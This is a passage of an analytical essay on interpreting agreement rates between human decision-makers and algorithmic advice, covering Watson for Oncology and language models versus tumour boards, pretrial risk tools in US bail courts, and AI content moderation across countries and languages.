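Three Chinese studies reported longer survival among patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice. If the treatment caused the difference, agreement with Watson would be a sign of good care. In Qingdao, Tian and colleagues found that stomach cancer patients survived an average of 30.0 months if their treatment matched and 16.4 months if it did not. Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, followed 175 patients in Wenzhou and found a death rate 2.8 times as high among those whose treatment didn't match (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.1).

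The most obvious alternative explanation is cancer stage. Patients with early cancer tend to live longer whatever their treatment, and Watson agreed with the doctors more often about these patients.

| Stage | Agreement, stomach cancer, Qingdao | Agreement, colorectal cancer, Wenzhou |
|---|---|---|
| I | 77% | 87.5% |
| II | 74% | 75.3% |
| III | 52.5% | 55.2% |
| IV | 48% | 47.1% |

In Wenzhou, 34% of the patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice had stage III or IV cancer, compared with 62.5% of the others. Suppose that 5% of patients with stage I or II cancer and 25% of those with stage III or IV died during the study, whether or not their treatment matched. Then about 12% of the matching group and 17.5% of the others would have died. The others' risk would be about 1.5 times as high even if Watson's advice made no difference. This ratio is within the study's confidence interval,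 though well below its main estimate.

Stage doesn't seem to explain the whole difference in Qingdao. The matching patients' death rate was 0.31 times that of the others before adjustment, and 0.37 times after adjustment for stage and two features of the tumour. (The paper's abstract presents the unadjusted figure as the adjusted one.) Matching patients also did better within stages II and III, but not significantly better within stage IV.

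However, the size of the effect is hard to reconcile with the paper's other claims. Tian and colleagues argue that S-1 plus oxaliplatin is about as safe and effective as other treatments, and 55 of the 107 patients in the non-matching group received it. If those 55 did as well as the matching patients, the other 52 must have had more than four times the matching patients' death rate to produce the adjusted result. Yet the 52 include 11 patients with stage IV cancer who had surgery after drug treatment, an approach Tian and colleagues believe improves survival. It seems more likely that the groups differed in ways the adjustment missed. For instance, 52% of the non-matching patients had the most extensive category of lymph node spread, compared with 37.5% of the matching patients.

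Mao and colleagues suggest that some patients with advanced cancer chose cheaper drugs or gave up treatment because they couldn't afford it. Poverty could then cause both the mismatch with Watson and the earlier death. They also mention 13 patients who received more chemotherapy than Watson advised and had a better prognosis, whereas one would expect a worse one if departing from Watson were harmful. Neither study assigned treatments at random, and Mao and colleagues followed patients for three years at most, so the survival results are weak evidence that Watson's advice was good.

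### Language models and tumour boards

More recent studies mostly compare tumour boards with language models. The 2026 review lists 15 such studies, ten of them from Germany. Agreement was 93% for 171 prostate cancer patients in Switzerland, 76% for 52 lung cancer patients in Spain and 16% for ten breast cancer patients in Germany. These figures are weak evidence of differences between the countries, because ChatGPT-3.5, now long out of date, agreed with German breast cancer boards in 16%, 50% and 83% of cases in different studies of at most 20 patients each.

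Results from the 2026 studies also vary widely, partly because the studies require different levels of detail. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, that a hospital can run on its own computers. For 17 patients, gemma-3-12b agreed with the board in 94% of cases on whether to aim for a cure or only to relieve symptoms, but it put the same treatment first in 35%. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 59% and 41%. The board saw the models' advice after reaching its own decision and made a substantial improvement in one case, after a model's output showed that a follow-up examination had not taken place.

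Some agreement rates that look good are easy to reach. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports agreement of about 60% to 70% on cancers of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas. But 77 of the board's 107 decisions were for chemotherapy, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed on the type of treatment 72% of the time. The paper suggests that disagreements may reflect the hospital's own practices or facts missing from the case summaries. That is plausible, but it needs the same checking as the explanations hospitals gave for Watson.

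Other results suggest that agreement also depends on the model or the type of case. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one model agreed substantially with a board, while a more cautious model agreed less. Local practice can't explain this difference, because both models were compared with the same board. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, ChatGPT's advice agreed fully with German guidelines in 21 of 30 cases. These included all ten stage I cases but only five of the ten stage II cases, so a hospital that sees more advanced cancer could expect a lower rate of agreement.

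Language models are much easier to localise than Watson was, because a hospital can include its guidelines in the instructions. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* found that Gemini 2.5, a general model from Google, agreed with a board more often with guidelines than MedGemma, a medical model, did without them. This doesn't show how much the guidelines helped, since the two models differ in other ways. A fairer test would be a version of the Dutch experiment in which one model is given the same cases twice, first with the local guideline and then with a foreign one. If the model disagrees with the local board just as often both times, differences between the guidelines are probably not the reason.

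## When decision-makers use a different threshold: bail courts

People at different sites can also act at different thresholds. Two judges may agree about a defendant's risk, for example, but only one grants release. American bail courts are a good source of evidence on this because many give judges a risk score and record thousands of decisions. A judge can usually release a defendant on a promise to return, release them under supervision, set bail (money the defendant must pay to leave jail) or detain them.

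The tools compute simple statistical scores and are far less complex than Watson or a language model. Most add up points for facts such as age, past convictions and missed court dates, which a clerk could do on paper.

### How a score becomes advice

One common tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a defendant. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, plus a third for violence. *Promoting Success*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a project that helps counties use the tool, explains that the assessment doesn't recommend release or detention. Each county draws up its own table, often called a release conditions matrix, to turn the scores into a level of supervision.

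Equal scores can therefore lead to different advice. A table from the City of New Orleans puts a defendant who scores 5 for risk of missing court and 5 for risk of a new arrest at risk level 5, the highest of five. In California, the Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts the same defendant at level 2 of 3. If judges in both places made the same decision about this person, one could be following the advice and the other overriding it.

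Scores may not be comparable across jurisdictions either. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Review* reports that each jurisdiction chooses which cases to assess and which charges count as violent. Bernalillo County, New Mexico, counts all arson. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work with such tools. One manager said that some counties in her state received finished scores from the state, while others calculated them from raw data with little guidance. In Virginia, the officers who prepare the assessment can change the tool's recommendation before the judge sees it if they give a written reason. A judge who follows the officer's recommendation may therefore be departing from the tool's.

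The tables also change over time. California Courts' *SB 36* (2024) lists 17 pilot counties, 14 with a table and three without. Napa County replaced its table in December 2021 and Tulare County in May 2022. An agreement rate that spans either change mixes two sets of advice, even if the judges behaved the same throughout. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the original scores, applying one table to every county and period, and recalculating agreement.

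A language model that advised judges would also have a threshold, but it would not be listed in a table, and rewording the model's instructions could change it. Evaluators would have to infer the threshold from how often the model recommended release. The best-known studies of judges and risk tools examine points-based scores, so their agreement rates may not apply to language models.

### Telling threshold from skill

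Suppose a tool recommends release for 800 of 1,000 defendants and advises against it for the other 200. The table shows three courts that depart from this advice.

| Court | Defendants released | Release advice followed | Advice against release followed | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient, same ranking of defendants | 900 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Stricter, same ranking of defendants | 700 | 87.5% | 100% | 90% |
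| Same release rate, different ranking | 800 | 90% | 60% | 84% |

The lenient court and the strict court have opposite policies but the same overall agreement rate. Evaluators can see the difference only if they measure agreement separately for each kind of advice. A more lenient court agrees more with "release" and less with "do not release", and a stricter court does the reverse. A court that sorts defendants differently from the tool agrees less with both kinds of advice.

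When a court and a tool release different shares of defendants, their disagreement rate must be at least the difference between the two shares. That minimum is ten percentage points for both the lenient and the strict court. Any disagreement beyond it comes from sorting. The third court releases the same share as the tool, so all 16 points of its disagreement come from sorting.

Judges who sort defendants differently from the score may know something it leaves out, which would make them more skilled than the tool, or they may be reacting to facts that don't predict anything. Telling which is true requires data on outcomes. The economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu address this problem formally in their work on radiologists by estimating skill and threshold together. The two are hard to separate because a radiologist who diagnoses more pneumonia than a colleague could have a lower threshold, a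 different level of skill, or both.

### Five boroughs with one tool

New York City comes close to a natural comparison of thresholds, because its five boroughs share a tool and a state law. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 arraignments (first court hearings) from 2021 to 2023. The tool scores each person from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to attend court, then recommends for or against release on recognizance (release on a promise to return). For a middle group, 4% of people, it recommends considering all options, and the study doesn't measure agreement for them.

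The tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of people, but judges granted it to only 63%. Judges followed the tool's release recommendations in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felonies and 30% of violent felonies. The boroughs differed most on nonviolent felonies.

| | Bronx | Brooklyn | Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent felonies: release advice followed | 72% | 58% | 39% to 43% |
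| Nonviolent felonies: advice against release followed | 67% | 91% to 97% | 91% to 97% |
| Violent felonies: release advice followed | 27% | 33% | 27% to 33% |
| Violent felonies: advice against release followed | 94% | 97% to 100% | 97% to 100% |

For nonviolent felonies, the Bronx looks like a more lenient court. Its judges followed release advice most often and advice against release least often. They would seem to trust the tool most if we looked only at the release advice, and least if we looked only at the advice against release. A simpler explanation is that they released more people whatever the tool advised. The same was true of misdemeanours, where they followed only half of the advice against release, compared with 75% to 89% elsewhere.

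But Bronx and Brooklyn judges may differ in more than their thresholds. Bronx judges followed 72% of the advice to release defendants and 67% of the advice against release. If they had ranked defendants exactly as Brooklyn judges did and only released more of them, they would have followed at least 83% of the advice against release, according to a standard model in which judges' impressions of risk follow bell curves of equal width. Bronx judges therefore probably rank some defendants differently too, unless differences between the two boroughs' cases explain the gap.

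The Bronx does not appear more lenient for violent felonies either. Its judges tied with Manhattan's for agreeing least often with release advice, and they also agreed least often with advice against release. These gaps are only a few points, and differences in the mix of violent felonies could easily produce them. Across the city, judges followed release advice in 48% of violent assault cases and 11% of firearm and weapon cases. A borough with a larger share of gun cases would have a lower rate of agreement with release advice even if its judges were no stricter.

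Here too, the agreement rate depends on what counts as a match. Supervised release counts as a departure from advice to release on recognizance, even though the person goes home either way. When the tool recommended release on recognizance for someone charged with a violent felony, judges chose it in 30% of cases, supervised release in 29%, and bail or detention in 41%. Counting both kinds of release as a match would raise agreement from 30% to 59%.

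### Manhattan before and after adjustment

Manhattan had the lowest or second-lowest agreement with release advice at every charge level. Its defendants also had the lowest average scores, more past convictions and more pending cases, and 11% of them reported no current address, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. Goh and colleagues adjusted for charges, demographics, criminal history, housing and year, for much the same reason one standardises for case mix. After adjustment, Staten Island had the lowest agreement, and Manhattan ranked in the middle with Queens. Judges in the Bronx and Brooklyn were still 11 and 9 percentage points more likely than those in Staten Island to follow release advice.

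How often judges agree with the tool can depend on the mix of cases, even when the tool gives the same recommendation. For nonviolent felonies, judges released 71% of people with a perfect score of 25 but only 37% of those who scored 19 or 20, although the tool recommended release for both groups. We would expect this pattern if judges roughly agreed with the tool's ranking but required a lower risk before releasing someone. A borough whose defendants mostly score just above the tool's cutoff will therefore have less agreement than one with many perfect scores.

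Thresholds can also change over time within a borough. In Queens, agreement with release advice for nonviolent felonies fell from 50% in 2021 to 40% in 2023, while the citywide rate fell only from 54% to 50%. The tool had not changed. Queens judges may have become stricter, different judges may have taken the cases, or prosecutors may have asked for bail more often. Goh and colleagues say district attorneys' policies could explain some of the differences between boroughs, but their study wasn't designed to measure this.

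A judge may also apply different thresholds to different people. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release, judges followed the advice for 43% of white, 32% of Hispanic and 26% of Black defendants. The tool had recommended release for almost the same share of each group. A borough's average agreement rate would not show these differences. Adjustment reduced the gap between white and Black defendants from 17 points to 9, partly because judges gave extra weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the score already includes. Some of the remaining gap could reflect details missing from the data, which put robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping into one category.

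### What New York judges may consider

Nobody knows whether the judges used the tool, which is a serious problem for all these rates. Judges receive its recommendation before the hearing but may not look at it. Goh and colleagues warn that agreement could be largely a coincidence, because judges consider many of the facts the tool uses.

It is also unclear how closely judges are legally expected to follow the tool. Under New York law, pretrial decisions should ensure that the defendant returns to court, and judges may not detain someone because they seem dangerous. Goh and colleagues argue that the tool's advice serves the law's purpose because it predicts court attendance. But judges must also consider factors listed in the statute, some of which aren't in the tool. Amendments in 2022 extended three of them to all cases: past violations of protection orders, a history of using or possessing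 firearms, and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm.

A judge who sets bail because of a defendant's history with guns could therefore be following the statute's list while departing from its purpose. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this tension but still see the low agreement in felony cases as a reason to train judges. Their best evidence is that, among people the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every court date, including 92% of those charged with violent felonies. However, this evidence has the selective labels problem, because the people judges detained might have done worse.

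The tool's advice already makes some allowance for judges' caution. For some scores between 12 and 18, its recommendation depends on the charge. People charged with violent felonies need a higher score to get a release recommendation, even though they are more likely than others to return to court. If the city used the same cutoff for everyone, the tool would recommend release for more of these people, and its agreement with judges would probably fall even if the judges' decisions stayed the same.

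### How much disagreement comes from the threshold

In a large county in the southeastern United States, judges were much more lenient than pretrial staff recommended. Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, compared judges' decisions with the staff's recommendations in 8,486 cases from 2017 and 2018.

| Staff recommendation | Judge released | Judge detained | Total |
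|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,515 | 352 | 1,867 |
| Detain | 3,635 | 2,984 | 6,619 |
| Total | 5,150 | 3,336 | 8,486 |

Judges agreed with the staff's recommendations in 53% of cases. They followed 81% of the recommendations to release but only 45% of those to detain. Staff recommended releasing 22% of defendants and judges released 61%, so even if both had ranked defendants identically, they would have disagreed on at least 39% of cases. They disagreed on 47%, which leaves only eight points for differences in how they ranked defendants.

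These results are weak evidence of whether judges trusted the tool, because the tool did not recommend detention. Bechtel and colleagues note that the county's matrix had no detention category and that staff could add that recommendation themselves. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) likewise advises that a matrix should never include detention. Staff recommended detention even for 52% of the people with the lowest score for missing court, so the 53% measures how often judges agreed with unusually strict staff.

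The staff's advice did carry some information about risk. Among released defendants whose cases had closed, 17% of those staff had wanted to detain were arrested again before their cases ended, compared with 7% of those staff had recommended for release. But the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the scores and other characteristics, so the staff may have added little to the information already in the scores.

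This study can't show whether judges agreed more in felony or misdemeanour cases, because it reports 5,505 felonies and 2,824 misdemeanours in one section and the reverse in another. The direction of disagreement also differs between courts with similar overall agreement rates. Bechtel and colleagues cite research on another southeastern district, which used a different tool, where agreement was below half because judges were often stricter than the advice.

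Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, provide a contrast with 37,855 cases from a mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges departed from the tool's advice in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention, or 18% overall. The tool recommended release for about 84% of defendants, and about 83% got out before trial. The difference in release rates can therefore explain only about one percentage point of the disagreement, and almost all of it comes from which defendants were released.

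Some of that sorting reflected defendants' ability to pay. The study counts a defendant as detained if the judge set bail and the defendant didn't pay it. If a judge sets the same bail for two people whom the tool recommended releasing, and only one can afford it, the judge will seem to have followed the advice for that person and overridden it for the other.

### Whether the overrides were any good

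Angelova and colleagues measured skill separately from threshold by comparing each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they found the score cutoff that would also release 80%, then compared how many people in each released group would miss court or be arrested again. A judge who ranks defendants as the tool does will do as well as the tool on this measure, even if the judge prefers to release more people, and a judge with useful extra information will do better.

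The outcomes of detained people are missing, but the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random. The researchers could therefore measure how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extend that trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone below a given score. The method depends on extending the trend correctly, though several ways of doing so gave similar results. Without the random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool.

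With it, the estimate was 90%. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the tool at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overridden the tool at random. But about 10% did better than the tool, which suggests they had noticed something relevant that the score left out.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, so agreement rates could not have identified the better ones. Both groups also overrode it at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Better judges were no more common among lenient judges than among strict ones. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

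These results come from one city, where the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In some other courts judges may lawfully weigh other things, and in New York they arguably must. In those courts, the same calculation could make a judge look unskilled for pursuing a different aim. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to single anyone out reliably.

### Judges who follow the advice more often

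A court's threshold is an average over its judges. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (RAND, 2024), Anwar, Engberg and colleagues found that judges varied widely in how often they followed recommendations to release. Fifteen percent of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The area a judge represented, their age and their previous occupation helped to predict the rate, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation by anything they observed about the judges.

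A small court's agreement rate could therefore change a lot when one judge retires. If three judges share the cases equally, and a judge who follows 75% of release advice replaces one who follows 35%, the court's rate will rise by about 13 points. The unexplained half could reflect chance, differences in cases and local pressures that nobody recorded, as well as the judges' personalities.

Judges who often followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely followed it, yet the two groups' defendants reoffended at the same rate. RAND concludes that the stricter judges could release more people without harming public safety.

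Whether that follows depends on whether the rate covers all defendants or only those released. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The strict judge releases 20, the lenient judge releases 60, and a quarter of the people each judge releases commit another crime. The rate among released defendants is the same, but five of the strict judge's defendants reoffend, compared with 15 of the lenient judge's. An equal rate among all 100 defendants would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean that the 40 extra releases produced no net increase in reoffending. Anwar and colleagues describe the rate as applying to the defendants assigned to each group of judges, which suggests that it covers all defendants.

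The result is less surprising if the researchers followed people for long enough. Detention prevents crimes outside jail only while it lasts, and someone who loses a job or home because of it may be more likely to offend later. But the finding only compares two groups of judges. If their defendants are similar, it supports moving strict judges some way towards the lenient judges' threshold. It doesn't show that every recommendation to release was safe, or that a judge who released even more people than the lenient group would see the same result.

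### When the advice changes but the score does not

If agreement depends partly on thresholds, changing only the advice should affect it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examines a natural experiment in Kentucky, using about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that period, court staff told judges whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new state law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring method stayed the same, so judges received new advice but no new information about risk.

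The legislature chose a much more lenient threshold than the judges had been using. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the change only 32% of all defendants had avoided money bail. Even if all of them were at low or moderate risk, the judges' earlier decisions would have matched the new advice in at most 36% of the cases it covered. Albright calculates that a cutoff in line with existing practice would have recommended leniency only for scores below 4, on a scale up to 24, but the law set the cutoff at scores below 14. With the lower cutoff, the same decisions would have agreed with the advice far more often.

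Judges responded by releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail more often, a rise of 10 to 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. For moderate-risk defendants close to the cutoff, the increase was about 50%. Another version of Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* gives 30% to 40% in its abstract, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

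Albright's explanation is that following the legislature's recommendation let judges share the blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the law now called for. Either way, the recommendation seems to have changed the judges' threshold without making them better at judging risk.

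Judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the new advice, which was the main reason Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores. Giving the same advice to every site can therefore widen a gap between sites if some follow it more readily than others.

### A tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania shows what can happen when judges ignore the tool. The state introduced a risk score for sentencing, not bail, in July 2020. The score doesn't recommend a sentence. If someone's risk of reoffending is low or high, the judge sees the words "Additional Information", which usually suggests ordering a background report on the person. Otherwise the judge sees "NA". An earlier design showed the judge the score and how it compared with other people's, but the state's sentencing commission removed this after public criticism.

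Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 people, including 15 judges from five counties, and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Even judges who supported risk scores in general found this one unhelpful. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, but those who did were probably more familiar with such tools than most judges. The commission's early analysis of the tool also found no effect on sentencing.

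Counties had their own customs about when to order background reports, and these would produce different agreement rates even if every judge ignored the tool. Suppose the tool suggests a report for 40% of people in each of two counties, but judges order reports for 90% of people in the first county and 10% in the second, regardless of what it suggests. The first county would appear to follow 90% of the suggestions to order a report, and the second 10%. If "NA" counted as advice not to order one, the first county would appear to follow that advice 10% of the time and the second 90%.

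This is in a sense a difference in threshold, but it isn't a response to the tool, since each county orders reports at the same rate whether or not the tool suggests one. In the Bronx, by contrast, judges released 72% of people charged with nonviolent felonies when the tool recommended release and 33% when it recommended against it. Their decisions were clearly related to the advice, though they could have reached them from the defendant's record alone. Better evidence that judges use a tool comes from the mid-Atlantic city, where release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice switched from release to detention.

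## When communities apply different standards: content moderation

When reviewers for a social media platform disagree with its AI, one may be assessing, for example, whether a post breaks the platform's rules, and the other whether it would offend people who live nearby. This differs from bail decisions, where the judge and the tool are both meant to predict much the same thing.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the usual process. A classifier, a model that sorts posts into types, estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Depending on the estimate, Facebook leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Reviewers record which rule the post breaks, and Meta trains its classifiers on those labels. A language model can do the same job from written instructions.

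Facebook's automated systems made 81% of its 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. In most of these automated removals, a person looks at the post only if somebody complains. The posts that both an AI and a human have judged are therefore an unusual sample.

### Which answer counts as right

Suppose an AI leaves up a post that mocks a religious leader. The platform's rules allow the post. The law forbids it in country A, where few people mind it, and permits it in country B, where most people find it offensive.

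| Standard | AI's decision in country A | AI's decision in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's rules | Right | Right |
| National law | Wrong | Right |
| Local sense of offence | Right | Wrong |

If reviewers in country B want the post removed and the AI would keep it, the agreement rate there will fall. The AI's decision is correct under the platform's rules but wrong under the local standard, so evaluators can't attribute the lower rate to a mistake by either side until they choose a standard.

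Platforms mostly apply their own rules. Meta checks a reported post against its global rules first, and considers national law only if the post passes. If the post breaks a country's law, Meta may block it in that country alone. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU sent about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content. About 19% led to removal under Facebook's rules and 0.8% to a block under national law. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions across all platforms in that period enforced the platforms' own terms.

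Many posts break both a platform rule and a law, so these figures don't show that law rarely matters. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, note that LinkedIn and Pinterest report such posts only as violations of their own terms.

### The same posts in five countries

Agreement rates from live moderation also reflect both the communities' different standards and their different posts. Researchers can remove the effect of different posts by showing everybody the same ones, as in the crossed design described earlier.

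*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared how people in five countries labelled 1,580 English posts. Five people from each country (Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the UK and the US) labelled each post as hate or not, after reading the same definition and examples. The majority in each country decided that country's label. All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts.

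Small panels often disagree anyway, so that doesn't necessarily indicate a deep cultural divide. The researchers also drew pairs of five-person panels at random from all the countries' raters.

| Panels compared | Posts with the same label |
|---|---|
| Australia and the UK | 83.7% |
| Two panels of mixed nationality (average) | 81% |
| Two countries (average) | 78.8% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |

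Panels from two countries disagreed on about 21% of posts, and panels of mixed nationality disagreed on 19%. Much of the disagreement between countries would therefore probably have occurred even if nationality made no difference. Comparing against mixed panels slightly understates the effect of nationality, because they also contain people from different countries. Comparing two panels from the same country would be better, but each country had only enough raters for one panel.

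The two pairs that agreed least both included Singapore. Its raters came from a different recruitment platform than the others, so the gap may partly reflect who signs up for such work there. Singapore's raters also agreed least among themselves, which tends to lower a panel's agreement with any other panel. Recruitment can't fully explain every gap, since South African and British raters came from the same platform.

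Some differences seem to come from knowledge, not values. One British post used "pikey", a slur for Gypsies and Travellers. Panels in four countries labelled it as hate, but the Australian panel did not, perhaps because the word is less familiar there. Every panel except South Africa's labelled a joke about Harlem, a historically Black district of New York, as hate. If a platform applied one rule against slurs, these differences would look like reviewers' mistakes, and a note explaining the reference might correct them.

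Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the disputed posts and attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, and 38% to subjective matters such as personal bias. But they inferred these reasons from the posts without asking the raters, and the two researchers who sorted the posts often disagreed at first (kappa 0.56).

### Twenty-one countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers far more of the world. Its 4,309 participants, in 21 countries grouped into eight regions, rated how offensive 4,554 English comments were. Each person rated 40 comments, and each comment had at least three raters from every region.

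People from the same region agreed with each other only slightly more than with people from elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and was about 0.10 between them. The difference was clearest for sub-Saharan Africa and North America, and there was none for the region that includes China. Region therefore has some effect, but individuals within a region differ a great deal.

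Comments about religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the regions most. For example, the majority in North America and the Arab countries found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, but the majority in Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa did not. Such a split may overstate how much the regions differ, because a region's verdict may depend on three people. For comments about social groups, the standard deviation of the regions' verdicts averaged 0.47. If every region had decided by tossing a coin, the average would have been between 0.46 and 0.50, depending on the formula.

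Having everyone rate the same posts rules out case mix as the reason agreement differs, but the difference could still come from chance or from how raters were recruited, what they value and know, and how readily they call something offensive. The results also don't predict agreement in ordinary moderation. Davani and colleagues chose half of their comments because earlier raters were likely to have disagreed about them, and everyone judged English text, including people who would normally read posts in Arabic or Portuguese.

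### Language models and translated posts

Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. It matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7%. Its agreement averaged 78.2% across the five countries, almost the same as the average agreement between two countries' panels.

When all five raters in a country agreed, GPT-4 matched them 95% of the time for the US and 87% for Singapore, so inconsistent raters don't fully explain the gap between the two countries. Telling the model to judge whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" slightly lowered its agreement with the Singaporean labels, to 73.3%. Newer models may know more about local usage, so evaluators would need to repeat the test on the model they use.

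A country may also be too large a unit. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests GPT-5.1 alongside classifiers built for particular languages and countries, including separate ones for Bengali, English, Kannada, Marathi and Tamil in India.

A model that serves many countries may also judge the same content differently in different languages. Testing for this requires parallel versions of the same content, because posts that people wrote in each language also differ in what they say. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) therefore translated 3,121 English Wikipedia pages into Chinese for its audit of what models refuse to discuss, instead of using the Chinese pages on the same topics. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures consistency across parallel versions with Fleiss's kappa, a form of kappa for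 more than two judges, in effect treating the model in each language as a separate judge.

Tests outside moderation give reason for concern that models' judgments vary with language. *Found in Translation* (2025) compared 12 models' answers to the same inputs in 30 languages and found that models can be highly inconsistent, especially open-weight models in less well-represented language families. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese and separately varied the language the models reasoned in. Changing the reasoning language shifted their verdicts about twice as much as changing the dilemma's language.

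If the same is true of moderation, two review teams could get different advice on identical posts because one team's system reasons in English and the other's in the local language. The difference would then come from the model's setup. Translation is an imperfect test, though, because a slur may have no equally strong equivalent. A bilingual reviewer should check that the translated post is as offensive as the original before anyone attributes a difference in advice to the model.

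### What European accuracy figures measure

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages. For January to June 2025, Meta reported the share of Facebook posts removed automatically and later restored.

| Language | Automated removals later restored |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
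| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Irish | 6.3% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

Facebook's AI may be equally accurate in Italian and Slovenian, even though the restoration rate is about four times as high in Italian. Meta warns that not all restored posts were errors and not all errors lead to restoration. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of removals in both languages. If Italian speakers appeal 90% of the wrongful removals, Slovenian speakers appeal 25%, and Facebook grants all those appeals, the restoration rates will be 18% in Italian and 5% in Slovenian.

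Restoration rates also depend on which rules the posts were removed under. Facebook restored posts after 55% of complaints about nudity removals but only 12% of complaints about hate speech removals. A language with more nudity cases could have a higher restoration rate even if the AI were equally accurate in every language. Meta's report also doesn't include the number of automated removals in each language, so readers can't calculate how much of the Maltese or Irish figure is due to chance.

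Meta's overall rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%. This is lower than the rate for any single language, so it must also cover content that the language rates leave out. That content includes Instagram, and may include accounts or posts with no identifiable language.

Reversal rates also rise as cases become more selected. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People who take a complaint that far probably have stronger cases than most, so neither figure is an estimate of how often platforms are wrong.

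Since July 2025 platforms have had to use a common template to report accuracy, precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and recall (another name for sensitivity). Trujillo and colleagues collected the first results, which cover the second half of 2025.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
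| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook can report 100% accuracy while missing almost half of the violations because violations are rare. If 100 posts in a million break the rules, and the AI catches 52 of them and wrongly flags two others, it classifies 99.995% of posts correctly. On YouTube's figures, a program that never flagged anything would also be about 98.9% accurate. YouTube's recall is so low that it may reflect an unusual way of counting.

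Languages are still hard to compare, even with the template. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, while X gave them for only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which is a poor substitute in a country such as Belgium, where people post in several languages. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

It also isn't always clear which decisions an AI made. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in these reports, but they marked none of their entries in the EU's database of individual decisions as fully automated. An evaluator who used the database to separate the AI's decisions from the reviewers' would get the wrong answer.

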